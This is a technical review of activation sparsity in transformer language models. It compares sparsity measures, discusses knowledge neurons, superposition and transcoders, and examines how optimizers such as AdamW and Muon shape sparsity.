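Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The sparsity is the share of neurons deleted at that point. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion weights, this method found 61 percent fewer active neurons than counting nonzero values did, so many nonzero neurons contributed almost nothing. A ReLU model with 2.4 billion weights reached a sparsity of 93.52 percent.

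The two studies differ on the effect of model size. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models tolerated more sparsity, while Luo and colleagues found that the level sparsity approaches with more training data depended only weakly on size. The difference may come from the models, since Luo and colleagues compared models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and the Gemma 3 models had 1 to 27 billion. The studies also used different metrics, and even choosing between a percentage and a count can reverse the result. When Li and colleagues widened T5's MLP blocks, the percentage of active neurons fell but their number rose. ρ behaves like the percentage because it divides by √d.

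### The four linear layers

The query-key-value projection and the MLP up projection take the residual stream as input, while the attention output projection and the MLP down projection take vectors computed within their own blocks.

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy et al., 2024) plots histograms of all four inputs in layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3-8B, using web text. The two inputs from the residual stream look roughly Gaussian, and the two from inside the blocks look more like Laplace distributions. *SparseLoRA* (Khaki, Li et al., 2025) shows the same split in LLaMA2-7B, though only for layer 20 and one sequence of text. The inputs of the down projection and the attention output projection follow Laplace distributions, while the input of the query and key projections is clearly less sparse. *Prox* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) also shows a Laplace-like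 shape at the down projection's input, in layer 8 of Qwen3-8B.

Deletion tests support what the histograms show for the down projection. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the 70 percent of neurons with the smallest magnitudes, and perplexity rose by less than 3 percent in most of the ten models they tested. Setting small inputs to zero at every linear layer raises perplexity more. When Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues did this to Llama-3-8B, its perplexity rose from 5.87 to 6.21 at 40 percent sparsity and to 9.06 at 65 percent.

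**Limits of pooled histograms.** These histograms pool the values of many tokens, whereas ρ is computed for one token at a time, so the histogram does not determine ρ. Suppose every token's vector is Gaussian, with a variance that follows an exponential distribution over tokens. The pooled histogram is then exactly a Laplace distribution, even though ρ is about 0.80 for every token. If the variance instead follows that exponential distribution over the coordinates of each vector, the histogram is the same but ρ is about 0.71.

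This matters most for the attention output projection, whose input is a weighted average of values from many tokens and can vary in size from token to token. That input also joins the outputs of all the attention heads, and differences in scale between heads would lower ρ. The histograms are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The input to the down projection can have a low ρ without any training. The baseline of 0.45 for random weights assumes that Swish behaves like ReLU, which is roughly true when the gate's inputs are large. When they are close to zero, Swish(z) is roughly z/2, so the down projection's input is like a product of two Gaussians and ρ is about 0.64. Both values are lower than the 0.71 of a Laplace distribution, so a Laplace-like input is not evidence that training made it sparse, although training clearly did so in the ReLU models of Li and colleagues.

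**Outputs.** The output of the up projection depends on the nonlinearity that follows it. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) trained four versions of the language model OPT 1.3B that differed only in their nonlinearity. The up projection's outputs began with the same distribution in all four versions but diverged during training. The closer the nonlinearity was to ReLU, the more the outputs concentrated around zero.

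The attention output projection and the down projection add their outputs directly to the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared the down projection's input with its output in Gemma 2 models by searching for circuits, small sets of coordinates that account for a particular behaviour. Circuits made of neurons, the coordinates of the input, needed significantly fewer coordinates than circuits made of output coordinates. This supports the contrast in sparsity between the two vectors, but it doesn't give a value of ρ for either one, because it measures how much each coordinate affects an answer, and a coordinate can have a large value but little effect.

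**The residual stream.** *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) describes GPT-2's MLP neurons as sparse but its representations after the residual stream as "not sparse at all". The paper also reports denser activations in CRATE than in GPT-2, even though CRATE's architecture builds sparse coding into its layers. However, the GPT-2 measurement used neurons inside the MLP block, before the block's output joins the residual stream, whereas the CRATE measurement included the residual stream.

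Outlier dimensions, however, can make ρ low even when the residual stream has a Gaussian shape. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studied these very large values, known as massive activations, in an eight-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. Without residual connections, they appeared in the first layer and gradually faded, but with residual connections they persisted from layer to layer. Massive activations also occur in the pretrained Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models.

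One such coordinate is nearly invisible on a histogram of thousands of values. But in a standard Gaussian vector of 768 coordinates, setting one coordinate to about 16 lowers ρ from 0.80 to 0.71, the value for a Laplace distribution. The inputs of the up projection and the query-key-value projection can therefore be dense in all but one coordinate and still have the same ρ as the sparser inputs inside the blocks.

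### Comparing the measures

The table applies the methods above to five kinds of vector. The last column gives the share of a vector's summed squares that is lost by deleting the 70 percent of its coordinates with the smallest magnitudes. A small loss means that the deleted coordinates contributed little to the vector's l2 norm.

| Vector of 768 coordinates | ρ | Exact zeros | Zeros after top-p, p = 0.9 | Summed squares lost |
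|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.80 | 0% | 35% | 22% |
| Laplace | 0.71 | 0% | 41% | 12% |
| Rectified Gaussian | 0.56 | 50% | 68% | 4% |
| Gaussian with one coordinate of 100 | 0.25 | 0% | 38% | 2% |
| 3 percent Gaussian, the rest zero | 0.14 | 97% | 98% | 0% |

The Gaussian and Laplace vectors differ by only 0.09 in ρ and 6 percentage points under top-p, but deleting small values removes almost twice as much from the Gaussian vector. A small difference in ρ can therefore strongly affect how much of a layer's input a computer can skip.

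The measures are hardest to interpret for the vector with one large coordinate. By ρ, it is far sparser than a rectified Gaussian, but top-p places it between the Gaussian and the Laplace vector because a single coordinate adds little to the l1 norm. Its small loss of summed squares is also misleading, because deleting most of the other coordinates barely changes a total that comes almost entirely from the large one.

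A count of exact zeros gives an upper limit on ρ, so the ReLU results can be converted at least partly. Critical sparsity gives no such limit, because it also depends on the later layers, the task and the chosen error tolerance. A sparsity of 70 percent from Szatkowski and colleagues and one of 70 percent from Luo and colleagues need not describe similar vectors. Comparisons within one study are safer, and they show that the down projection's input is sparser than the inputs from the residual stream, whether researchers use histograms or top-p.

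The difference between layers also makes a single average over the network harder to interpret, such as the one Liu, Wang and Zhang plotted for each optimizer. The average can fall because the MLP neurons became sparser or because a few residual stream coordinates became very large. The training experiments provide values for each layer, which are more informative.

### Variation across layers and tokens

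Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained gated models with AdamW, replacing Swish with ReLU so they could count zeros. Their 1.5-billion-weight model had 5,632 neurons per layer and activated 911 of them on average, about 16 percent. They also trained versions with a penalty on the l1 norm of the neurons' activations. One penalty strength reduced the average to fewer than 30 active neurons and left benchmark scores almost unchanged. The profiles below were measured on this penalized model over about a million tokens.

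The first two layers had the fewest active neurons. The number then rose to a peak in the first half of the network. Within a layer, the token with the most active neurons often had more than ten times as many as the average token.

Sparsity varies with depth differently in other models. In the T5 and ViT models of Li and colleagues, the first few and last few layers were denser than the middle ones. In LLaDA-8B, the earliest and latest layers tolerated the most sparsity. Khaki and colleagues found that deleting channels in LLaMA2-7B did less harm in deeper layers than in shallow ones. These models differ in nonlinearity and training objective, and the LLaDA-8B and LLaMA2-7B experiments measured tolerance to deletion rather than activity.

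The tokens with the fewest active neurons in the penalized model were often fragments of web links, such as "doi" and "nih", and pieces of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". The text that follows them is usually easy to predict. Tokens that carry more information about a passage, including "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde", activated the most neurons. The number of active neurons also fell steeply from the first tokens of a sequence to later ones.

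Averages hide this unevenness. With the strongest penalty Cetin and colleagues tried, tokens activated less than one neuron on average, but a small fraction still activated several hundred. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they deleted small inputs while a model was processing a prompt, with most of the damage coming from the initial tokens. The mean of ρ over a whole text can therefore be typical of ordinary tokens but quite wrong for the few that activate the most neurons.

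### Sparse activity and stored knowledge

Researchers often think of the MLP block as a memory. In this view, each neuron's column of the down matrix stores something the model has learned, and the neuron's activation determines how much of that column the block adds to the residual stream. A sparse activation then means that the model reads only a few entries from its memory. Cetin and colleagues note that their hump in the first half of the network fits earlier work placing much of a model's knowledge retrieval at those depths.

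The number of active neurons is a poor guide to where a model stores knowledge. A model that correctly completes "nih" inside a web link has learned something specific, yet "nih" was among the tokens with the least activity. High activity may mean that a token needs more computation, whether or not the model has stored more about it.

Li and colleagues tested whether sparsity comes from what a model learns. They trained ViT on images with random labels, and in every layer fewer than 10 percent of neurons were active. The model could still have memorized these labels, so they also trained a model on random images and labels generated throughout training, with no pair repeated. The activations still became sparse. For a simplified network, they proved that the first gradient steps push activations down, and they suggested that the training process itself produces much of the sparsity.

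Luo and colleagues measured models at many points during pretraining. With more training data, ReLU models became sparser and Swish models became denser, although both performed about equally well on benchmarks. If sparsity tracked the amount of stored knowledge, it should have changed in the same direction in both, so this result is another reason for caution.

Sparser neurons are not always easier to interpret either. Bai and Ma scored each neuron by having one language model describe what activates it and another predict its activations from the description. CRATE scored higher than GPT-2 on average at every size from two layers up, despite its denser activations. Bai and Ma also trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2's neurons, which re-express the activations as a longer and much sparser vector. The resulting vectors were almost 99 percent sparse, and they scored higher than both models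 on short pieces of text but only about as well as GPT-2's own neurons on longer ones.

Different coordinates can become active even when the level of sparsity stays steady. As LLaDA-8B refined a passage of code, about 80 percent of its coordinates could be zero at every step, but the set active at the end had little overlap with the set active at the start.

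## Familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the activations that carry facts

If activation sparsity reflects stored knowledge, a model's activations should differ between material it has learned well and material it has not. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that the activation vector at the very end of the network is sparser for harder or less familiar inputs, and concluded that well-learned material produces dense activations. Research on MLP blocks suggests the opposite, because it traces single facts and skills to small numbers of neurons.

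### Harder questions and sparser final states

Jin and colleagues measured the last hidden state at the last token of the prompt. This is the residual stream vector after the final transformer layer, from which the model predicts the next token. They tested Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to about 70 billion weights and several Llama 3 models. They had the models answer immediately, because the patterns were less stable when the models wrote out their reasoning first.

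Two of the measures were top-k energy and Hoyer sparsity. The third, effective rank, uses each coordinate's share of the summed squares, p_i = h_i² / Σh², where h is the last hidden state. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy −Σ p_i log p_i, divided by the number of coordinates d. It ranges from 1/d to 1, is lower for sparser vectors, and is about 0.48 for a Gaussian vector.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems at five difficulty levels, the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B became steadily sparser as difficulty increased. The absolute correlation with difficulty was above 0.89 for all three measures. Jin and colleagues then sampled 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, which scores difficulty from about 1 to 10, and again found sparser states for harder problems, with p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷.

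The effect on any one problem is weaker than these figures suggest. With 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a p-value, but it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. For top-10% energy, the correlation was 0.27 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. A correlation above 0.89 is plausible only for averages over the five levels of MATH-500. Jin and colleagues describe the effect as noisy on individual examples and clear only across a dataset.

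Researchers added five or ten plausible wrong options to multiple-choice questions that already had ten options, leaving the questions themselves unchanged. The states became sparser with each addition in nearly all of the 14 subjects. Extra options also make the prompt longer, so this test does not fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

Some prompts contradicted stored knowledge with a false statement, such as that an equation shows the equality of nine expressions rather than two. In Qwen2.5-3B, false context raised top-5% energy by about 0.06 and Hoyer sparsity by about 0.04, compared with true context. That rise in Hoyer sparsity is equivalent to a fall of about 0.04 in ρ, less than half the difference between a Gaussian and a Laplace vector.

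When the background text grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and the question stayed the same, activations in the final layers became sparser, while those in the intermediate layers barely changed.

Another experiment helps to separate unfamiliarity from missing knowledge. Qwen2.5-1.5B was given different kinds of context, then had to complete a sentence about a fact such as the colour of the inside of a mango.

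| Context before the question | Example | Top-5% energy |
|---|---|---|
| Related and true | Bananas are white inside | 0.572 |
| Irrelevant and true | The capital of Canada is Ottawa | 0.582 |
| Related and false | Bananas are green inside | 0.598 |
| One random word | "Promotion" | 0.760 |

Answering the question requires the same stored fact in all four cases, so the differences cannot come from whether the model has learned it. The false statement changed the measure only slightly, while a stray word changed it a lot. The last hidden state seems to depend on how odd the prompt is as a whole.

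These vectors are also very far from Gaussian. The largest 5 percent of coordinates hold 57 to 76 percent of the summed squares, compared with about 28 percent in a Gaussian vector and 42 percent in a Laplace vector. Outlier dimensions are a likely cause, since Qwen 2.5 models have massive activations. If so, a "sparser" state may only mean that those few coordinates grew. The effective ranks for this experiment, 0.60 to 0.68, do not help settle this because they are inconsistent with the definition. If the largest 5 percent of coordinates hold 57 percent of the summed squares on average, the average effective rank cannot be above about 0.5.

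Jin and colleagues also used sparsity to choose worked examples for a prompt, matching both the topic and the sparsity of the new question. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6 percent of MATH-500 with these examples and 75.2 percent with examples chosen by an existing method. The gap is seven problems out of 500, which is small enough to be chance.

### A model trained on invented facts

Outsiders cannot be sure which facts were in a commercial model's training data, so Jin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on their own synthetic knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by named relations. Each training example was a short string such as "Q12 P5 Q7", meaning that relation 5 links entity 12 to entity 7. The model had to predict the last entity.

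Logical rules connected the facts. A rule might state that if relation 1 links x to y and relation 2 links y to z, then relation 3 links x to z. This gave three groups of test items:

1. Facts from the training data, which the model could memorize.
2. Unseen facts that follow from rules of three or more steps.
3. Unseen facts that follow from rules of one or two steps.

The short rules were harder because they were easy to satisfy, so several answers were often consistent with the graph.

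Over 5,000 training steps, the activations of the largest model, with 1.34 billion weights, became sparser on its training items and then denser again. Top-5% energy rose from about 0.275 to about 0.318 after roughly 1,300 steps, then fell to about 0.278 by the end. Accuracy climbed from near 10 percent to above 60 percent during the rise and stayed at about 75 percent during the fall.

Jin and colleagues call the rise in sparsity feature selection and the fall feature consolidation. In their account, a model first learns a task by strengthening a few useful coordinates, then spreads what it has learned over many. Frequently seen material completes this second stage and becomes dense. Unfamiliar material stays sparse because it does not complete the stage. They describe density as a "learned privilege of data familiarity".

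The changes are small, which makes this harder to accept. A Gaussian vector has a top-5% energy of about 0.279, almost exactly the model's value at the start and end of training. Even the peak of 0.318 is only about a quarter of the way from a Gaussian vector to a Laplace vector. An untrained network's final states were also as dense as the trained network's, so density alone cannot be evidence of mastery, although training may still pass through a sparser stage.

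The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar items is a more direct test. The table gives top-5% energy, in percent, for the two largest models.

| Weights | Steps | Accuracy, memorized | Accuracy, hardest | Energy, memorized | Energy, hardest | Gap in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 billion | 2,000 | 85% | 44% | 27.70 | 27.78 | 0.08 |
| 0.17 billion | 2,500 | 81% | 37% | 27.64 | 27.76 | 0.12 |
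| 1.34 billion | 1,500 | 78% | 37% | 30.28 | 30.84 | 0.56 |
| 1.34 billion | 2,000 | 83% | 34% | 30.00 | 30.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.34 billion | 2,500 | 81% | 38% | 29.60 | 30.11 | 0.51 |

In the largest model, the hardest items were about half a percentage point sparser than the memorized ones, though accuracy differed by more than 40 points. Items of medium difficulty fell in between. In the smaller models, the gap was about a tenth of a point, and the medium items were no sparser than the memorized ones.

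Jin and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear trend in small models to their limited capacity. But the model with 0.17 billion weights showed almost no gap even though it answered 85 percent of the memorized items correctly at 2,000 steps, more than the largest model did at any of the three checkpoints.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar items also did not grow during the second stage, as it should have if familiar items become dense and unfamiliar ones lag behind. Between 1,500 and 2,500 steps, the energy of the memorized items fell by 0.68 points and that of the hardest items by 0.73. Both became denser at about the same rate, although the model still got most of the hardest items wrong. The simplest reading is that the final layer's whole output drifted during training, whether or not the model could answer the question.

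### The proposed mechanism

Jin and colleagues support their account with a theorem about a simplified model. It describes how the final state h_i of training example i changes over time:

dh_i/dt = −(1/n) Σ_k K_ik g_k − λh_i + r_i.

Here n is the number of training examples, g_k is the gradient of the loss on example k with respect to that example's final state, and K_ik is how strongly training on example k moves the state of example i. The term λh_i is the shrinking effect of weight decay, and r_i is everything else. In the simplest case, where a single linear layer produces the states, K_ik is the dot product of that layer's inputs for the two examples, which also determines interference under a plain gradient step.

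The theorem describes how the average magnitude of the coordinates, (1/d) Σ|h_j|, changes during training. Early on, weight decay can outweigh the gradients, so the average falls. Later, if the model still gets some training examples wrong and their gradients line up with the coordinates already in use, those gradients can outweigh weight decay, and the average rises.

The theorem has three problems as an explanation of the experiment. First, it is about average magnitude, which depends on a vector's size, unlike ρ and top-k energy, so it does not establish a change in sparsity. Second, weight decay drives the theorem's first stage, but the training run used none. Third, the growth in the second stage comes from examples the model still gets wrong, because mastered examples have small gradients and contribute little, whereas the consolidation account needs mastered examples to be the ones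 that become dense.

Even a convincing mechanism would apply to the last hidden state, which is unusual because no linear layer inside an attention or MLP block reads it. It goes only to the output matrix, which turns it into scores for the next token. Liu, Wang and Zhang's comparison of optimizers concerned the inputs and outputs of the linear layers inside the network. Jin and colleagues found that the trend was weak or reversed in the middle of the network. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was −0.09, so harder problems gave slightly denser states there.

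### Facts as keys and values

The view of the MLP block as a memory owes much to Mor Geva and colleagues, who in 2021 described its weights as keys and values. For the older block without a gate, the output is

y = Σ_j f(k_j·x) v_j,

where x is the block's input, f is the nonlinearity, k_j is row j of the up matrix and v_j is column j of the down matrix. The key k_j determines which inputs activate neuron j, and the value v_j is what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues collected the pieces of text that activated each neuron most strongly and asked people to describe what they had in common. Keys in the early layers tended to match surface patterns, such as a particular last word, and keys in the later layers matched topics. Some values in the later layers raised the scores of words that were likely to come next.

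Even then, the neurons in that study responded to about 3.6 recognizable patterns each, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They gave the model several differently worded sentences with the same fact missing and calculated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer. They called the neurons that scored highly across the wordings the "knowledge neurons" for that fact, and typically found about four. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 30 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by a similar amount.

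Later researchers questioned what such experiments establish. In 2024, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues showed that the same editing methods could change grammatical behaviour, such as whether a noun agrees with the word before it. They concluded that these neurons hold patterns of text, and that calling this knowledge is an oversimplification. Peter Hase and colleagues had found in 2023 that the layers where a popular tracing method located a fact were not reliably the best layers to edit to change it. A small set of neurons can therefore influence a fact even if most of the relevant information is stored elsewhere, because removing one component from a chain of computation can break the result.

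### How many neurons have one meaning

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes small artificial models in which the most common and important features get their own neurons and rarer ones overlap. If large language models work the same way, new training would be less likely to disrupt common facts than obscure ones, which would share their neurons with many others.

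To get around superposition, researchers began to train a second network on a model's activations and study that instead. One such network, the transcoder, is much wider than the MLP block it imitates, but only a few of its units, called features, are active for each token. Researchers hoped that each feature would have a single meaning even if the neurons did not.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared features with neurons in 13 transcoders trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features were near copies of single neurons, with input and output weights that both closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of four Gemma models, these features made up 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations. They were rare in early layers. When the same transcoder was retrained from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were copies of neurons.

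The same study explains why each neuron in a gated MLP block should count as two units. Write g for the output of the gate half at one neuron and u for the output of the value half. When g is large and positive, Swish leaves it almost unchanged, so the neuron's activation is roughly

gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²].

A strong positive activation requires u + g to be large, and a strong negative one requires u − g to be large in magnitude. The sum and the difference are each the dot product of the input with a fixed vector, and the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the positive and negative sides of a neuron respond to different inputs. A neuron that looks polysemantic may therefore be just two monosemantic units joined together.

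With the sides separated, the strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. Keeping only the strongest neurons for each token and training a linear correction to the output gave next-token predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, but reproduced the MLP block's output less accurately. Skills can also be concentrated in a few neurons. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and deleting the transcoder features that matched them cut accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

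In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. One neuron in an image model became famous for responding to both cat faces and car fronts, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that they share. Other neurons seem to have come to detect new things by association. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

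In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron sides have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. The estimate depends on how loosely "one job" is defined. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. For GPT-2 XL, an older model, Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons, compared with the 1.7 percent that an earlier project could interpret, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable.

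Weak activations matter as much as strong ones for the question of stored knowledge. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that neurons looked much more mixed when the sample covered their full activation range. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues (2026) tied different concepts to different activation ranges within one neuron. Changing a neuron only within the range for one concept did less damage to other concepts than switching it off entirely. So a neuron can have one clear function when strongly active and still make small contributions to many other things.

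Some knowledge also has no neuron of its own. Transcoders had features for 75.6 percent of a set of specific two-word phrases, but almost none of the phrases had an individual neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons together. A fact may therefore depend on a particular combination of neurons, each of which is also part of other combinations.

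Researchers can look for clear meanings in a neuron's weights without running the model on any text. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) multiplied neurons' weights by the model's vocabulary matrix, which gives every word a score. For neurons with one coherent concept, the scores had high kurtosis, meaning that a few words scored far from the rest. This is sparsity over words instead of neurons, and it suggests that a value column with a clear meaning strongly affects only a small part of the vocabulary.

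### Sparse neurons and a dense residual stream

An MLP block can turn a sparse vector of neurons into a dense output, because the down projection multiplies each neuron by a whole column of weights. Take a block with four neurons and a residual stream of four coordinates, where the columns of the down matrix are

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

If only the first neuron is active, with a value of 3, the neurons are as sparse as possible (ρ = 0.5), but the output, (3, 3, 3, 3), is as dense as possible (ρ = 1). If all four neurons have the value 1, the neurons are completely dense, but the output is (4, 0, 0, 0), with ρ = 0.5. The matrix reverses which case is sparser because it mixes the coordinates.

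In a large model, the columns will not cancel so neatly. Suppose their entries are independent Gaussian numbers. A single column then has ρ of about 0.80, and so does a weighted sum of a hundred columns, because a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. The density of the output therefore doesn't depend on how many neurons produced it. The residual stream also adds up the outputs of every attention and MLP block, so its final density depends on much more than one layer's neurons.

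This weakens the link that Jin and colleagues draw between a sparse final state and a model using fewer of its learned features. Fewer active neurons would not normally make the sum sparser, though they could if their columns all had large weights at the same coordinate, creating an outlier dimension. Evidence from inside MLP blocks also points against the link, since Cetin and colleagues found the fewest active neurons on easily predicted tokens and more on tokens that carry information. Easy material can therefore activate few neurons and still produce a slightly denser final state.

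A vector that is dense in its coordinates can still be sparse in the sense that it combines only a few directions. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, modelled each activation vector as x ≈ α₁f₁ + … + α_m f_m, where the f's are learned directions and only a few of the coefficients α are nonzero. For example, a vector along (1, 1, 1, 1) has no zero coordinates, but it needs only one coefficient if that direction is one of the f's.

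They fitted the directions by minimizing the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the l1 norm of the coefficients. On artificial data with a known number of active directions, their measure recovered that number when it was below about 20. By this measure, the token embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and other small models (the vectors that enter the first layer) were much sparser than Gaussian data. In four BERT models, the vectors were sparsest in the first and last layers.

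Even when activations are sparse, training on new text can change much of what the down matrix stores. A plain gradient step changes each column in proportion to its neuron's activation, and Swish seldom outputs exactly zero. Training can therefore change a column even when its neuron is only weakly active, and these weak activations are the hardest to interpret.

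## Training experiments: how the optimizer changes sparsity and memorization

Training the same network on the same text with different optimizers provides good evidence that the optimizer changes activation sparsity. The evidence for the proposed explanation for this is weaker, and the memorization results mostly count against the idea that networks with sparser activations store more.

### AdamW and Muon on the same text

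Liu and colleagues took the architecture of GPT-2-small, replaced its nonlinearity with SwiGLU and trained it on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The AdamW and Muon runs used the same peak learning rate (0.003), weight decay (0.1) and batch size (240 sequences of 1,024 tokens). Their version of Muon rescales its steps to a root-mean-square size comparable to that of AdamW's.

The sparsity measurements come from models trained for 4,000 steps, or about 1 billion tokens. The models in the forgetting experiments trained on about eight times as much text.

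With ρ averaged over all the linear layers, separately for inputs and outputs, AdamW gave much sparser activations than Muon, most clearly at the inputs. SignSGD also gave sparse inputs. The differences between optimizers generally followed the same pattern when the averages were split into the four linear layers, and when some vectors were split further into queries, keys, values and the two halves of the up projection.

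A network with random weights would have a ρ of about 0.80 at three of the four inputs and between 0.45 and 0.64 at the input of the down projection, for an average of 0.71 to 0.76. If a trained network's average were close to that range, its inputs would be about as dense as those of a random network.

### How a limit on the step defines an optimizer

The explanation that Liu and colleagues offer starts from a general recipe for building optimizers. At each step, choose the weight change that lowers the loss fastest, subject to a limit R on the size of the change. The answer depends on how one measures the size of a matrix. They use

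‖A‖_{α,β} = the maximum over x of ‖Ax‖_β / ‖x‖_α.

This is the largest factor by which A can enlarge a vector, using the lα norm for the input and the lβ norm for the output.

When α = 1 and β = ∞, the α → β operator norm of a weight update equals its largest absolute entry. Limiting this norm to R lets each weight move by up to R independently, and the loss falls fastest if every weight moves by the full R against its gradient, as in SignSGD. When α = β = 2, the norm equals the largest singular value, and the best update has all its singular values equal to R, which Muon's step approximates. Liu and colleagues also label AdamW (1, ∞) because they treat it as a refined form of SignSGD.

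Suppose the gradient is a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which has a strength of 4 along the direction (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1). The SignSGD step is −R times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which has a strength of 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so the step has no component in the weaker direction. The Muon step is −R times the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which has a strength of 1 along both, so the step is equally large in the two directions.

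The definition of the norm implies that any layer y = Wx satisfies

‖y‖_β ≤ ‖W‖_{α,β} ‖x‖_α.

From this, Liu and colleagues infer that an optimizer labelled (α, β) regularizes, or tends to keep small, the lα norm of the inputs and the lβ norm of the outputs. They compare this with Lasso, a statistical method whose l1 penalty is well known for producing sparse solutions. On this account, AdamW makes inputs sparse by keeping their l1 norm small, and makes outputs dense by keeping their largest coordinate small. Muon acts on the l2 norm, which does not depend on how a vector's size is spread across its coordinates, so it favours neither sparse nor dense vectors.

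### Bounds and penalties

An upper bound on the output does not penalize the input. Lasso adds a multiple of the l1 norm to the loss, which pushes every nonzero coordinate towards zero with the same force, however small it is. The training loss here contains no such term. The inequality also holds for every matrix and every pair of norms, whichever optimizer trained the weights, so it cannot by itself favour the l1 norm over the l2 norm.

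The inequality can even suggest the opposite result. Rearranging it for AdamW gives

‖x‖₁ ≥ ‖y‖_∞ / ‖W‖_{1,∞}.

A layer with small individual weights needs an input with a large l1 norm to produce an output of a given size. Suppose no weight may exceed 0.1. The input (5, 0, 0) can then produce an output coordinate of at most 0.5, while (2.89, 2.89, 2.89), with the same l2 norm, can produce 0.87. A cap on individual weights therefore lets dense inputs produce larger outputs than sparse inputs of the same l2 norm. This argument is loose too, because the optimizer caps each step and not the accumulated weights, but neither version implies a pressure towards sparse inputs.

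The residual stream is also hard to reconcile with this account. AdamW should give dense outputs and sparse inputs, but the outputs of earlier attention and MLP blocks add up to form the inputs of later ones. Liu and colleagues suggested that nonlinearities, attention mixing, normalization and residual connections might explain the difference, and left the mechanism to future work.

They present the account as an intuition, to be judged by whether it predicts the measurements. If it does, it would be useful even without a derivation. Their theorem about forgetting also assumes the predicted pattern, so the quality of the tests matters.

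### The two extra optimizers

Because AdamW and Muon differ in more than their norms, Liu and colleagues also tested the account on two more optimizers built from the same recipe, labelled (1, 1) and (∞, ∞). If the account is right, (1, 1) should produce sparse inputs and outputs, and (∞, ∞) should produce dense ones. They report that inputs were consistently sparser for the optimizers with α = 1, and outputs were sparser for those with β = 1.

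The appendix to the May 2026 paper defines the (1, 1) norm with row sums and the (∞, ∞) norm with column sums, which is probably the wrong way round. Among inputs with an l1 norm of 1, the l1 norm of the output is largest when the input is 1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and the output is then one column of the matrix. The (1, 1) norm is therefore the largest sum of absolute values in any column, and the (∞, ∞) norm is the largest such sum in any row.

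For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) has an (∞, ∞) norm of 2, its largest row sum, because the input (1, 1) has an l-infinity norm of 1 and produces (2, 0). Its (1, 1) norm is 1, its largest column sum, because no input with an l1 norm of 1 produces an output with an l1 norm above 1.

The pseudocode has the same reversal. Row Max Descent, labelled (1, 1), changes only the weight with the largest gradient in each row. This is the best step under a limit on row sums, so it is the (∞, ∞) optimizer. Column Max Descent, labelled (∞, ∞), is the (1, 1) optimizer.

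If the training code follows the pseudocode, the (∞, ∞) and (1, 1) labels are swapped and both extra results contradict the account. The real (∞, ∞) optimizer would have produced the sparse activations that the account predicts for (1, 1), and the real (1, 1) optimizer would have produced the denser ones. If the code instead stores its matrices with one column per output, the published labels are right and the results support the account. A swap is more likely, because PyTorch usually stores one row per output, as in the paper's own notation.

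Row Max Descent could make inputs sparse for a simpler reason. For one token with input x = (3, 1) and output gradient δ = (1, −2), the weight gradient has rows (3, 1) and (−6, −2). The largest entry by magnitude in each row is in the first column, because the first input coordinate is larger. The update therefore makes every output depend more on that coordinate. Real steps average over many tokens, which weakens the effect, but over a long run the effect could concentrate the network's signals in coordinates that were already large.

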